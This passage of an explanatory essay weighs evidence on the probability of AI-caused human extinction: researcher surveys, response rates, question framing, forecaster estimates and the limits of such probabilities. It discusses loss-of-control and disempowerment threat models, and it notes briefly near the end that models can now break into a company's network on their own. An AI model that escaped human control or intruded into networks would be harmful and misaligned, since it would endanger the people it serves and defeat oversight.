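Ball also objects to the story that technical progress is as inevitable as a law of nature. That objection does concern the second step, which says that people will have strong incentives to build dangerous systems, because incentives depend partly on the law and on what investors will pay for. Many who most fear extinction would agree with Ball on this, since they want governments to stop the race.

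### What thousands of researchers answered

Surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict one another. In one large survey, the typical researcher put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. In another, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

The first is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that respondents saw one of three versions of the main question, assigned at random:

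- the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"
- the chance that this happens because people cannot control advanced AI
- the chance that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years.

The median answer was 5% for two versions of the question and 10% for the one about losing control. These cannot all be careful estimates, because the first version covers every way AI could cause the outcome, including loss of control, so its probability must be at least as high. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

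The means are higher than the medians because a few people gave very high estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for the 100-year version. In the published paper, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance.

Some researchers object to the AI Impacts survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part and complained that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider the risk a real concern. AI Impacts concedes that its wording mixes extinction with disempowerment, and that many respondents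 may have been thinking of disempowerment.

University College London ran the other survey, which *Nature* described in April 2026. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 10.6% were about malicious use, the most common category, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk made up 3.4%, or about 126 people.

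That figure is better evidence of what researchers worry about most than of how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The survey also counted related worries separately, with 4% naming alignment and control, 2% superintelligent or sentient systems and 1% people losing their agency. Adding these to existential risk gives about 10%, or slightly less because one answer could fall into several categories. The survey dates from June and July 2024, before most of the progress that alarmed people in 2026.

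Still, O'Donovan and colleagues show that the typical researcher is not preoccupied with extinction. Of those they surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The researchers' answers seem to depend heavily on what they expect AI to become. About 5% of those who considered human-level general AI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

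### Who answers, and how the question sounds

The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Suppose 38% of those who replied see at least a 10% risk. The share among all the researchers invited could then be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others agree, to 91%, if all of them do. The replies alone cannot narrow this range, so it helps to know why people took part.

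AI Impacts has some good evidence that activists didn't produce its survey result. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", it paid people $50, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman AI gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. But this also means that much of the result comes from people who had barely considered the question.

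The London survey did not pay respondents and had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started it. AI Impacts puts the figure at 4%, because the final analysis included only 4,260 of the 99,516 people invited. O'Donovan and colleagues admit that the people who chose to respond are unlikely to be perfectly representative. They also criticise the AI Impacts survey for asking researchers to predict things nobody can know, and point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs it.

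Different groups can also respond very differently to the same statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that asked whether people agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, but in 2024 only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Because the polls took place at different times, differences between the groups may not explain the whole gap.

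The question's format matters even more. In one study that AI Impacts discusses, researchers first told people the odds of some rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike (about 1 in 300,000), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. A change of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have replicated the result, and that someone who means 0.0001% would be more likely to round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%.

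Professional forecasters are also more sceptical than AI specialists. In a 2022 tournament, people with strong records of predicting world events gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. This is some of the best survey evidence that the warnings are overstated. But the same forecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and models reached that standard in 2025. Their skill at predicting events such as elections and wars may not carry over to a technology that advances this quickly.

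Other surveys find no consensus about what to fear most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8%, and the second, the centralisation of power, by 23.5%. If the experts had chosen at random, each item would have received 12.5%. The five-year limit makes the survey a poor test of opinion about superintelligence.

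*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that experts disagree partly because many skilled researchers have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. A sceptic could answer that people usually study those ideas because they are already worried.

AI Impacts ran a newer survey in 2024 but still lists the results as "coming soon", so they can't yet show whether opinion has changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a different survey, published in November 2026, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That suggests widespread unease, but it is not an estimate of the risk of extinction, because a researcher could favour slowing down out of concern about job losses or cyberattacks.

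### A probability without a frequency

An airline can estimate the risk of a crash by dividing the number of crashes by the number of flights. Nobody can do this for extinction by AI, because it has never happened and nobody has built the systems that might cause it. Humanity's survival so far is little reassurance, since people could only ever observe a world in which humanity had survived.

The percentages are therefore statements of opinion. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* range from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a spread too wide for an average to be useful. According to Axios, people inside a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public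 hears it as it would a safety engineer's warning about an aircraft.

The sceptics' claim that the risk is negligible is also an estimate, and it has no better data behind it. Carlsmith's numbers imply a risk of about 8% if people can build the systems he describes. Suppose a sceptic accepts that they can, and disputes only his fifth number, the chance that people fail to recover from a trillion-dollar AI disaster. To get the risk below one in a thousand, the sceptic would have to believe that people would recover at least 199 times out of 200. Zitron avoids this by denying that people can build such systems, but recent progress has weakened that objection more than any other.

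Several moderate doubts can together lower the estimate a lot, though. Someone who accepts the first step but thinks each of the next four is only half as likely as Carlsmith does ends up at about 0.5%. They could fairly call Hubinger's estimate greatly overstated, and the surveys and laboratory tests would not prove them wrong. But no airline could accept a 0.5% risk, because if one flight in 200 crashed, hundreds of aircraft would go down every day.

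A small or uncertain risk of extinction doesn't have to dominate policy. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommended that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent dangers, but that policymakers also learn how the existential threat would arise. That division of effort is harder to defend now that models can break into a company's network on their own.
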